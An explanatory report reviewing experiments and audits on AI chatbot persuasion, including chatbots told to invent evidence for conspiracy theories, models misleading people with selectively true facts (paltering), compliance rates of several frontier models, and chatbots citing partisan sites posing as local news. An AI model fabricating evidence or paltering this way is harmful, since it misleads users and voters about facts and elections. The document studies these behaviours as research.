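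Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at the 500 conversations that their analysis predicted would be the most persuasive. These moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. The table shows how many claims these conversations contained. The figures in the last two columns are rough because each is one average multiplied by another.

| Conversations | Claims | Share inaccurate | Inaccurate claims | Accurate claims |
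|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 5.6 | 16.0% | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Most persuasive | 22.5 | 30.0% | 6.8 | 15.8 |

Someone in one of the most persuasive conversations therefore heard almost seven false or misleading claims in about ten minutes, compared with roughly one in an average conversation. (The preprint reports 22.1 claims, 29.7% of them inaccurate, which gives 6.6.) They also heard more than three times the average number of accurate claims, so the table can't show which kind changed their minds.

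In the second experiment, the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up evidence whenever this would be more persuasive than the truth. This version talked to 1,840 people, and the same model with the ordinary facts prompt talked to another 961. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The deceptive version was 0.73 points less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant (the interval runs from 1.74 points less to 0.28 points more).

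So telling this model to lie brought little or no benefit. But the result is almost no evidence of whether a false claim persuades as well as a true one, because the two groups heard nearly the same proportion of false claims. The comparison therefore can't support a subheading in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, which describes AIs as "equally persuasive when they're telling the truth or lying".

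A second analysis compared average persuasion across conditions, accounting for both the total number of claims and the number of inaccurate ones. In the third experiment, each additional accurate claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, and each additional inaccurate claim with only 0.01 points more. Accuracy itself may not explain this difference, because the conditions differed in other ways and a model that makes more mistakes may also argue worse. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain noted that neither this paper nor the one in *Nature* claims that inaccurate information is more persuasive. They show only that inaccuracy and persuasion tended to rise together.

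### Taking the facts away

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots are less persuasive without facts. Before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, they had voters talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In Canada and Poland, they told some of the chatbots not to use facts and evidence.

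Lin and colleagues report that the ordinary conversations changed people's preferences between the candidates more than traditional video adverts typically do. The conversations also changed how people said they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares people whose chatbot argued for each candidate with people whose chatbot argued for the rival.

| Election | Candidate | Rise in people saying they would vote for the candidate (percentage points) | Effect of barring facts |
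|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | Harris | 3.1 | Not tested |
| US, 2024 | Trump | 2.2 | Not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | Carney | 8.4 | No significant difference |
| Canada, 2025 | Poilievre | 9.8 | 6.9 points smaller |
| Poland, 2025 | Trzaskowski | 9.5 | No significant difference |
| Poland, 2025 | Nawrocki | 6.3 | No significant difference |

Barring the chatbot from using facts had a clear effect only on support for Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative candidate in Canada. His support rose by 7.20 percentage points over an ordinary conversation, but by only 2.46 points when the chatbot had to avoid facts. The lack of a clear effect for other candidates is weak evidence that facts didn't matter, because the estimates are imprecise. For example, the interval for Rafał Trzaskowski's 9.5-point gain runs from 4.5 to 14.4.

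Summaries of the paper suggest a larger effect. PsyPost reports that the chatbots' persuasive power fell by more than half without facts and evidence, and *Science*'s commentary, *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, describes a substantial reduction. Both seem to refer to the study's broader measure of candidate preference. A small shift in preference may not change anyone's vote, so the two measures can differ without contradicting each other.

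Like the facts prompt, this experiment changes more than the number of facts. A chatbot that can't use facts can't tell a voter what a candidate has promised to do about housing, and it may come across as evasive. The drop in persuasion shows that facts help a chatbot persuade, at least in some elections, but not that 20 facts are better than five.

Lin and colleagues also found that the ordinary chatbots relied on relevant facts and evidence and made little use of sophisticated psychological techniques. Some of this evidence was wrong. Lin and colleagues report that in all three countries, chatbots made more inaccurate claims when they argued for the candidate on the right. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai argue that AI persuasion "can exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'", even when the models have explicit instructions to stay truthful.

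### Making the chatbot write less

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) comes closest to directly testing the effect of factual density. The study limited how much a chatbot could write and how fast.

The researchers first compared chatbots given the facts prompt with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the chatbots moved them by 4.6 points more. The chatbots' replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

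In the next experiment, the researchers limited some chatbots to about 51 words per reply and made them wait about 92 seconds before answering. These limits made the chatbots 4.2 points less persuasive. They were then no more persuasive than 43 of the debaters, who had returned after two four-hour coaching sessions with the AI (estimated difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations with the limited and unlimited chatbots lasted about the same number of turns, so shorter conversations can't explain the drop.

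This is good evidence that much of chatbots' advantage over skilled people comes from how much they can say, but it doesn't isolate the effect of facts. Cutting a reply from 294 words to 51 also removes explanations, examples and answers to objections, and a minute and a half of waiting may make a conversation partner seem slow or unsure. A cleaner test would hold length and speed constant and change only the number of claims.

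The coaching offers a second, weaker test. After it, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, which implies that they went from about three claims to between four and five. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims should have added only about half a point, far too little for the experiment to detect, so the result doesn't show whether density matters.

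The chatbots' advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew relatively little about an issue (7.0 points) than among those who knew relatively more (5.4 points). This fits the idea that facts account for some of the persuasion, since new information should have more effect on people who know less. But people who know little about an issue may also hold their views less firmly, which would make them easier to persuade by any method.

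An earlier experiment fits the idea that brevity limits chatbots. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Chen, Kalla and colleagues compared a chatbot that argued for immigration with a video of a human advocate, and found no detectable difference in how persuasive they were. In the median conversation, the chatbot wrote 258 words in total, fewer than in a single average reply in the contest with the debaters. But the model and the subject were also different, so brevity may not be why the chatbot did no better than the video.

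### Claims and named sources

None of these experiments shows whether naming a source makes a political claim more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues counted claims whether or not they came with a source. By their rules, "cities with rent control lost 12% of their rental units" would probably be one claim with or without "a 2021 report by the Harwick Institute found" in front of it. A statistic also counted the same as a date or a plain statement about what the law says, so the results don't show whether numbers are more persuasive than other kinds of claims.

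The facts prompt asked the models to cite studies and experts, so sources may account for some of its success. The team could check this, since the software was instructed to keep any source when it copied out a claim. Outsiders would find it harder because the researchers have not released the raw conversations, for privacy reasons. A count of sources would also have the same problem as the count of claims, because models that named more sources would differ in other ways.

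Lin and colleagues' study also can't separate the effect of sources from the effect of facts, because removing facts from the chatbots' answers also removed any sources that came with them. Neither team compared the same claims with and without their sources.

The best available guide to the effect of naming sources is O'Keefe's older work on human speakers, which found a small gain in persuasion. This gain may overlap with the one from the facts prompt, so the two can't simply be added. Most of the experiments O'Keefe pooled used static messages, whereas someone talking to a chatbot can ask where a figure comes from.

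### How long the effect lasts

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted some participants again a month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. At that rate, an initial shift of nine points would shrink to between three and four. Lin and colleagues also contacted voters again weeks later and found that about a third of the initial change remained, according to PsyPost.

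A third of the effect lasting for weeks is a lot for one short chat. But the British figure averages over all the prompts, so it doesn't show whether opinions changed by facts last longer than opinions changed by stories. It also doesn't show what people remembered. Someone might keep the opinion but forget the statistic that led to it, and then correcting the statistic later might not undo the change.

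### Would people have these conversations?

All of these studies paid people to talk about politics. The British participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but they continued for seven on average, which suggests that many found the conversation interesting. But they had signed up for a survey, and a chatbot raised the subject. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, people also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues say that perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion is the difficulty of getting people into long political discussions.

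*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a test under more ordinary conditions. For eight weeks, people used a chatbot for their own purposes while it looked for chances to argue about universal basic income (UBI), a regular government payment to everyone. UBI came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the group never encountered the subject. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings went on to have more than twice as many conversations in which the chatbot tried to persuade them, but they were no more persuaded than the rest.

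A hidden campaign of this kind is different from a chatbot answering a user's question about rent control with many statistics. Such questions seem to be a small share of what people ask. The same paper cites figures for Claude from the last week of September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 0.51% of American conversations concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues, broadly defined, came up in 5.75%.

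These are small shares of a very large number of conversations, so many people get political information from chatbots. But the chatbots in the experiments were instructed to persuade people, and ordinary chatbots usually aren't. An ordinary chatbot may give facts on both sides, or facts that support whatever the question assumed. The nine-point average therefore estimates how much someone could change opinions by setting up a chatbot to persuade people, and is a poor guide to the effect of a normal answer.

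## Do invented facts persuade as well as true ones?

A chatbot that argues for a false conclusion and is allowed to make up evidence can change people's minds about as much as one that argues for a true conclusion. This is the main finding of Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. It doesn't quite show that invented facts persuade as well as true ones, because in most of the experiments the chatbots arguing for false conclusions made mostly true claims.

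### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot, which the researchers had randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and rated their confidence again. In all but the third experiment, the prompt allowed the chatbot to invent evidence for either side. People sent four or five messages on average, and the typical chat in the first three experiments lasted between five and six minutes.

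Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure so that their belief could rise or fall. If they had tried to convert skeptics and talk believers out of their theories, they would have been comparing two different kinds of people.

Study 1 used a version of GPT-4o that the research organization FAR.AI had retrained to refuse almost nothing. Belief started at 55 on average. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot argued against it. Study 2 used the standard GPT-4o with OpenAI's usual safeguards, and belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. The difference in size between the rise and the fall was not statistically significant in either study. The safeguards made little difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to.

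One participant in Study 2 thought the government might be using chemtrails to control people's behavior. GPT-4o agreed and made up evidence for it, and the participant's confidence rose from 49 to 99.

In Study 1, debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promoting the theory moved only 7% that far, a difference the averages don't show. The pro-conspiracy chatbot more often persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it, while the debunking chatbot more often got people to drop it.

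### How much of it was false?

The researchers had a search-based AI model from Perplexity score each claim from 0 to 100 for accuracy, and they counted claims scoring below 40 as false. The table covers the three experiments with GPT-4o. "For" and "against" refer to the side the chatbot was told to take.

| Study | Version of GPT-4o | False claims, for | False claims, against | Rise in belief, for | Fall in belief, against |
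|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 11.8% | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| 2 | Standard | 22.8% | 4.5% | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| 3 | Standard, told to be truthful | 5.9% | 4.0% | 4.6 | 11.0 |

A conversation contained about 12 or 13 checkable claims, so when the standard model steered someone toward a conspiracy theory, it made about three false claims and nine or ten that scored 40 or higher. Most of the evidence for the theories was therefore not false, even though the same software rated 91% of the theories themselves false and 2% true.

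So the nearly equal results for the two sides in Studies 1 and 2 compare false conclusions with true ones. These results can't show whether the three false claims were more or less persuasive than the others.

### Telling the chatbot not to lie

Study 3 comes closer to testing the effect of the false claims themselves. Its prompt no longer allowed the model to invent evidence and instead added a truth constraint, an instruction to persuade using only accurate claims, even if the conspiracy had never happened. The debunking chatbot received the same instruction.

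Debunking worked about as well as before, but promoting a theory raised belief by 4.55 points, a little over a third of the effect in Study 2.

Part of the reason is that the model often failed to argue its side. In 14.8% of the pro-conspiracy conversations it did not really try, and when the researchers read through 60 of these, they found that it had often started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in such conversations. In the rest, the model kept 64% of the effect it had in Study 2, or a little under eight points. Those numbers roughly add up:

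0.852 × 7.8 − 0.148 × 14.4 ≈ 4.5

By this arithmetic, the model lost about four points because its arguments for the theories were weaker and about three because it sometimes argued against them. Costello and colleagues write that the constraint worked "largely" through the second effect, but by their figures that effect accounts for slightly less than half of the loss.

The four points lost through weaker arguments are the best evidence that inventing facts helps a chatbot persuade. The accurate claims were probably less convincing than the ones the model would have made up. A shortage of claims doesn't seem to explain the loss, because the number of checkable claims per conversation barely changed (12.6 in Study 2 and 12.0 in Study 3).

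This comparison is imperfect, though, because the researchers recruited people for the two studies separately, so nobody was randomly assigned to an honest or a dishonest chatbot. A model that has to be truthful may also add more caveats or sound less certain, which could make it less persuasive whatever facts it uses. On the other hand, the model presumably gave up most often on the theories with the least real evidence. The remaining conversations would then cover the easier cases, and requiring honesty would reduce persuasion by more than four points for an average theory.

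### Misleading people with true statements

When only about one in 17 of its claims was false, the model could still move people almost eight points toward believing theories that were nearly all wrong. Costello and colleagues attribute this to paltering, which means using true statements to mislead.

To take an example that isn't from the paper, suppose someone wonders whether the Moon landings were faked. A chatbot could truthfully say that NASA lost the original data tapes of the Apollo 11 broadcast and later concluded that it had probably erased and reused them. If the chatbot doesn't mention that recordings of the live broadcast survive, this true information moves the listener closer to believing that the landings were faked.

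Costello and colleagues describe this as a gap between local truth, the accuracy of each claim, and global truth, the accuracy of the conclusion. The truth constraint worked well for local truth but only partly for global truth. The model could evidently stop inventing evidence when told to, but it was still instructed to persuade people of something false, and it could follow both instructions by using true facts selectively.

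The quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 10.7 points in Study 1 and 11.5 in Study 2, only slightly less than the average for all pro-conspiracy conversations. This may not mean that false claims added little persuasion, because the most accurate conversations may have been about the theories that required the fewest invented facts. The topics included the assassination of John F. Kennedy and the origin of Covid, for which a chatbot can find far more suggestive true material than for a flat Earth.

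### Four newer models

In Study 4, the researchers assigned each of 1,272 people to one of four models, all among the most advanced at the time. Each model had its developer's normal safeguards, and the prompt again allowed it to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to argue for the conspiracy theory.

| Model | Conversations in which it complied | False claims | Change in belief |
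|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

When asked to argue for the theory, GPT-5.2 argued against it in 62.5% of the conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%, so people ended up believing the theory less. Its instructions didn't require it to be truthful, so this behavior came from how OpenAI had built it.

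Among the other three models, a higher share of false claims didn't go with more persuasion. Claude's share was about half that of Grok and Gemini, and Claude moved people the most. If anything, the relationship was reversed, but three models are far too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways. Gemini's result is also imprecise, with an interval from 11.1 to 21.2, and it complied slightly less often. At most, the comparison suggests that making more false claims doesn't reliably increase persuasion.

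When arguing against the theories, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Most of the three models' effects, whether raising or lowering belief, were much larger than GPT-4o's. The newer models also wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, twice as many as the standard GPT-4o, and the typical chat lasted almost ten minutes. Length may explain some of the difference, as it seemed to in the contest between chatbots and debaters.

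A model's willingness to mislead also depends on the subject. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to persuade people on subjects such as radicalization and child sexual abuse, while Gemini 3 Pro went along with almost any request. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 promoted conspiracy theories nearly every time it was asked. A model can evidently have safeguards against the most harmful kinds of persuasion and still mislead people on other subjects.

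### Which side did people rate higher?

In Studies 1 and 2, people rated the misleading, pro-conspiracy chatbot better than the debunking one. In Study 1, they scored it 6.15 out of 10 for telling them things they had not heard before, compared with 5.14 for the debunking chatbot. They also rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and found it less adversarial. Their trust in AI generally went up after talking to either chatbot, and slightly more after talking to the pro-conspiracy one. They saw the two as about equally biased.

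Costello and colleagues suggest that people had picked theories they found half-plausible, so one chatbot agreed with them and the other told them they were wrong. Invented evidence may also sound newer than real evidence, since nobody has heard it before.

Their combined analysis of all four experiments seems to show the opposite. It reports higher ratings among people "assigned to debunking", by 0.23 standard deviations for the chatbot and 0.09 for trust in AI. That sentence probably names the wrong group. The trust gap was the same size in each of the first two studies, where it favored the pro-conspiracy side. The four separate ratings of the chatbot in those studies also favored that side, by about a quarter of a standard deviation on average. For the combined result to point the other way, the last two studies would have had to favor the debunking chatbot by about 0.7 standard deviations,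 which the paper would surely have mentioned. The discussion section also states that people preferred the pro-conspiracy chatbot.

If that is right, people's ratings again didn't match how much they changed their minds. They rated the misleading chatbot more highly, but it didn't persuade them significantly more than the other one did.

### Corrections and sharing

After the final ratings, the researchers told people in the pro-conspiracy group that the chatbot had misled them, and had them talk to a second one that rebutted the false claims. In Study 1, belief dropped by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first chatbot conversation. In Study 2, it dropped by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below that level. The participant who had become almost certain about chemtrails ended with a belief rating of 10.

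So a second conversation can undo the effect of the first, at least within the same session. But this correction was close to ideal, because it came within minutes, admitted the deception outright, and came from a chatbot that could read the whole first conversation. Someone misled by a chatbot at home gets no such correction. The researchers also didn't check whether people still remembered the correction weeks later, which matters because older research on the sleeper effect found that discredited messages sometimes regain influence.

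In Study 4, people also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the chat, and said how likely they were to share it. After a chatbot debunked the theory, the proportion who would post in favor of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the proportion who would post against it rose by 22.2. Promoting the theory did much less. The proportion who would post in favor rose by 8.8 points among people who talked to Claude and 8.5 among those who talked to Grok, but neither increase was quite statistically significant. It didn't clearly change with Gemini, and it fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2.

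Among conversations in which the model complied, debunking shifted posting about three times as much as promoting did. The paper also reports a ratio of 28 for the full sample, but that mostly reflects GPT-5.2 arguing for the wrong side.

People may be more careful about what they post under their own names than about what they privately half-believe, since posting nonsense can be embarrassing. The posts were hypothetical, though, because Costello and colleagues could not reasonably ask people to spread conspiracy theories. Changes in belief were also only weakly related to changes in willingness to share.

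### Written arguments, headlines and quizzes

In an early Anthropic test in 2024, Durmus and colleagues used several prompts to have language models write short arguments about issues on which few people have fixed opinions, such as online content moderation and the ethics of space exploration. According to *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025), the most persuasive prompt let the model make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources. This result is mostly of historical interest, because the models are long out of date and people only read a text, but it is one of the few in which invention was more persuasive on policy-like issues.

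In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs About Misinformation More Often than Honest Explanations*, Danry and colleagues (2025) also found an advantage for deception. An AI system told people whether a statement was true or false and explained why. Explanations that argued for the wrong answer changed more minds than honest ones. This may partly be because honest explanations had less room to move people who already had the right answer. Explanations with faulty logic were less effective, which suggests that readers do examine arguments, but only for flaws they can see in the text, such as a missing step. An invented fact is harder to notice because it looks like any other fact.

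A chatbot can mislead people by mistake. *Fact-checking information generated by a large language model* (2023) found that people believed true political headlines less when an AI fact-checker wrongly labeled them false.

Quiz questions have right answers, which makes it easier to compare true and false advice. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had people take a quiz while either a chatbot or a paid human tried to steer them toward the right answer or a wrong one. The chatbot was more persuasive than the humans in both cases, and it made people more accurate when it argued for right answers and less accurate when it argued for wrong ones.

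Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied persuasion over several conversations. In their first experiment, 123 students answered puzzles about physics, probability and logic, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which was allowed to give false information. In the last conversation, the model always argued against the student's answer. It persuaded the student 82% of the time when arguing for a wrong answer and 76% of the time when arguing for the right one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

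The experiment's design favored this result. The last puzzle was one the student had been particularly unsure about, and the puzzles were chosen to be counterintuitive, so students initially got only about half of them right. They had little knowledge to check the chatbot's claims against. Across all four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that true arguments had an advantage only when people had been very confident in their first answer. Costello and colleagues also chose people who were unsure, so their finding that the truth had no advantage may not hold for people who know a subject well.

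Students in the experiments needed feedback to notice that a chatbot was unreliable. When they saw the right answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently accurate chatbot 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the accurate one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48%. Students who got feedback could tell that a chatbot was often wrong, but not whether it was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose. People rarely get such feedback on political questions, so a reader who accepts a false figure about rent control will probably never find out.

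### Why invention might help only sometimes

Costello and colleagues think that false claims work because people can't check facts in the middle of a conversation, so anything that looks like a fact can persuade them. If so, a false claim should be as persuasive as an equally specific true one on any subject, unless the person knows better or has time to look it up. The puzzle results fit this explanation well, and so does the lack of a link between false claims and persuasion among Claude, Grok and Gemini.

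But this alone can't explain why the truth constraint made the pro-conspiracy chatbot less persuasive. If people can't tell true claims from false ones, replacing three false claims with three true ones shouldn't have reduced its persuasiveness.

Whether inventing facts makes a chatbot more persuasive may depend on how much good evidence is available. There is plenty of real evidence against most conspiracy theories and little for them, so a chatbot promoting one gains a lot from being able to make things up, while a chatbot debunking one gains almost nothing. This is the pattern in Study 3. On this account, readers still can't spot the inventions, but inventing helps a chatbot only when the true evidence it could use instead is weaker.

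The two accounts can both be true, but they lead to different expectations for ordinary policy questions. If lying helps simply because readers can't check the facts, it should help on these questions too, since a chatbot can always inflate a 12% loss of rental housing to 40%. If lying helps because real evidence is scarce, it should add little, since both sides of a debate about housing or taxes can cite real studies and figures.

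The available tests on policy questions found no detectable benefit from lying, but this is at most weak evidence for the second account. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate evidence, but it made hardly more false claims than the model they compared it with, so neither account would predict a visible difference.

Timm and colleagues ran the other test. They had 33 people debate GPT-4o-mini on issues such as importing prescription drugs and limiting space tourism. With a plain prompt, the model moved opinions by 0.782 points on a seven-point scale. When it was told to use statistics, and to make them up if no real ones existed, it moved them by 0.823. Each figure has a margin of error of about 0.45, so the true difference could plausibly be as large as 0.6 or 0.7 in favor of fabrication. That is equal to about ten points on a scale from 0 to 100, more than the whole effect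 of an average conversation in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. (The same people took part in both kinds of debate, which could make the real margin somewhat narrower.)

The study also didn't cleanly compare false figures with true ones, because the second prompt asked for statistics as well as allowing fake ones. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of genuine and fabricated figures. Some of the invented figures were also badly chosen. In one debate with someone who wanted companies to disclose more about their impact on the climate, the model made up figures on how much this would cost the companies.

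The version that did best, at 1.146 points, combined fake statistics with details about the person's background and personality. Three copies of the model drafted each reply in a private discussion. In one discussion, the copy in charge of statistics cited a survey by a "Digital Safety Institute", which found that 62% of social media users thought moderation led to healthier discussion. The reply the participant saw kept the 62% but credited it only to "a study". Timm and colleagues take this version's success as a sign that well-aimed fake statistics are persuasive. It could equally be due to the personal details or the extra drafting, and with so few people it could also be luck.

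If inventing evidence helps mainly when real evidence is scarce, "policy questions" is too broad a category. Researchers have studied national debates about taxes and immigration for decades, but there may be no research on a rent control proposal in one medium-sized city. A made-up report would help a chatbot told to win an argument about that proposal more than it would help one debating the minimum wage. Models are also most likely to invent references by accident on obscure subjects, where readers are least likely to notice.

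## What sources stand behind chatbot answers about elections?

Less than two weeks before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the public radio network NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th Congressional District cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, said he had the most detailed published plan, and linked to a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. Huo (2026) reported in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that the Beacon had published only 16 stories, all about McCann.

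This citation could pass every check described so far, because the Beacon exists, the link works, and the page may describe McCann's plan accurately. But a voter who sees the name will probably assume the Beacon is a local newspaper whose reporters compared the candidates. It is closer to an advert for one of them. Even if all 16 stories are true, a site that covers only one candidate can mislead by paltering. Opening the link helps less than usual, because the page also looks like local news. Hovland and Weiss's students also had little more than a name to go on when they trusted a medical journal that probably didn't exist.

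### Partisan sites that look like local papers

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how often chatbots cite partisan sites that resemble local news outlets. Its analysts published the audit through Politico on September 25, 2026, and Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) summarizes the results. The analysts gave seven chatbots election prompts involving 12 of these sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

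The rate was highest for ChatGPT (70.8%), followed by Copilot and Perplexity (54.2% each), Claude (50%), Gemini (41.7%), Meta AI (37.5%) and Grok (29.2%). These percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, which would make the gap between Claude and Perplexity a single answer. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok, 17 answers against 7, is harder to explain by chance.

The 48.2% figure probably overstates how often chatbots cite partisan sites when voters ask about elections in general, because NewsGuard asked questions that involved particular partisan sites. The audit also counted citations rather than false statements, so an answer could count against a chatbot even if everything in it was true.

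Chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more during the period, so the gap doesn't show that chatbots are biased toward the left. The two figures add up to exactly 48.2%, which implies that no answer cited both kinds of site. In 7.7% of answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site, although other links sometimes followed.

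A site's name can give no hint of its politics. One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, runs The Alaska Navigator, and American Independent Media runs The Alaska Independent. When the Juneau Independent, a local news outlet, reported who was behind the two sites, it had to explain that it was not connected to The Alaska Independent.

NewsGuard has a financial stake in these results. It sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings of news sites inside ChatGPT and Gemini, and its finding that chatbot answers contain almost no warnings is a good reason to buy the extension. This calls for caution about its choice of sites and prompts, but less about its counts.

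In NPR's test, ChatGPT cited a network of sites posing as local news in 19 responses, about half of the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). The security firm VisionHeight identified 37 sites in the network. Ten of them, including the Kalamazoo Beacon, each promote one Democrat in a close House race. NPR could not find out who runs the sites, and the House Democrats' campaign arm denied involvement. Huo reported that Google's products avoided promoting them, so a chatbot can search the web without doing so.

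### Sites made for chatbots

Some publishers write mainly for chatbots. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda, which spread false claims across the web to influence chatbots' answers rather than to persuade readers directly. Later that year, NewsGuard found that chatbots sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian propaganda sites made to resemble them, according to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025).

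In the United States, one man used AI to build the Ballot Brief, a site meant to influence what chatbots say about the election. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes Washington Post tests in which ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of election answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first used nonprofits' established voter guides, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the Post's second round of tests.

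When a chatbot retrieves pages to answer a question about one candidate's position in one district, few pages will closely match. A site that publishes a page on exactly that topic can therefore reach voters through the chatbot, even if few people visit the site itself. Voters then read the site's claim in the chatbot's words, with the site named as if it were an independent source.

### How chatbots handled foreign propaganda

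Chatbots did better in a test that NPR and NewsGuard ran in July 2026, which NPR described in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or groups aligned with them. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had actually shelled. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access, and NPR compared the answers with NewsGuard's fact-checks.

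An answer counted as a debunking if it started with a correct reply or challenged the false premise, analyzed the claim or its sources accurately at some point, and reached the right conclusion. About three-quarters of the chatbots' answers (roughly 135 of 180) met this standard. All six chatbots rejected the premise about the monastery.

When NPR compared chatbots with search engines, it counted only complete failures to challenge the false story. A page of search results failed if every relevant link on it repeated the story uncritically. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Most of the summaries still debunked the story. Google's appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and usually debunked it. Microsoft Bing's usually didn't, but they appeared for at most 14 questions, which is a small sample. Google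 objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and that people rarely ask such questions.

A chatbot can attribute a false claim to a trusted source. Asked whether thousands of wounded Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, Meta AI credited the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. Meta AI said it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. NPR did not count the answer as a debunking.

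These results are compatible with NewsGuard's September audit, which counted the sources in chatbot answers, while NPR graded the answers' conclusions. A chatbot can cite a propaganda site and still reject its claims. The chatbots in NPR's test linked to state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines did. Those sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its answers that debunked the story. The sources may have caused the failures, or few other sources may have been available for the hardest questions.

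The other sources a chatbot can find probably matter too. NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 stories, whereas a question about affordability in one Michigan district may have no independent answer online. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools are wrong more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

The day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked video falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*.

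### Which sources chatbots usually cite

Audits that start from voters' questions rather than from a list of suspect sites find mostly ordinary sources. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the largest one, and its founder describes the results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). The researchers took common election questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, applied them to 63 close races and put them to seven AI products. By late October they had 151,872 answers with 1,571,181 citations, about ten per answer. Local and regional news accounted for 17% of the citations, national news for 10.8%, social media for 6% and campaign websites for 4.6%.

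The mix changed when the question repeated an attack on a candidate. The share of reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%, local news rose to 31%, and partisan outlets reached 8.3%. (The researchers tested only attacks on Democrats.)

A figure of 8.3% sounds far lower than NewsGuard's 48.2%, but one is a share of citations and the other a share of answers. If an answer has ten citations, and each has an independent 8.3% chance of being partisan, the chance of at least one is:

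1 − 0.917¹⁰ ≈ 0.58

Partisan citations probably cluster in some answers, which would make the share of answers containing them lower than if they were spread evenly. The category includes both openly partisan outlets and imitation newspapers. Still, partisan sources can appear in a large share of answers even if they are a small minority of citations.

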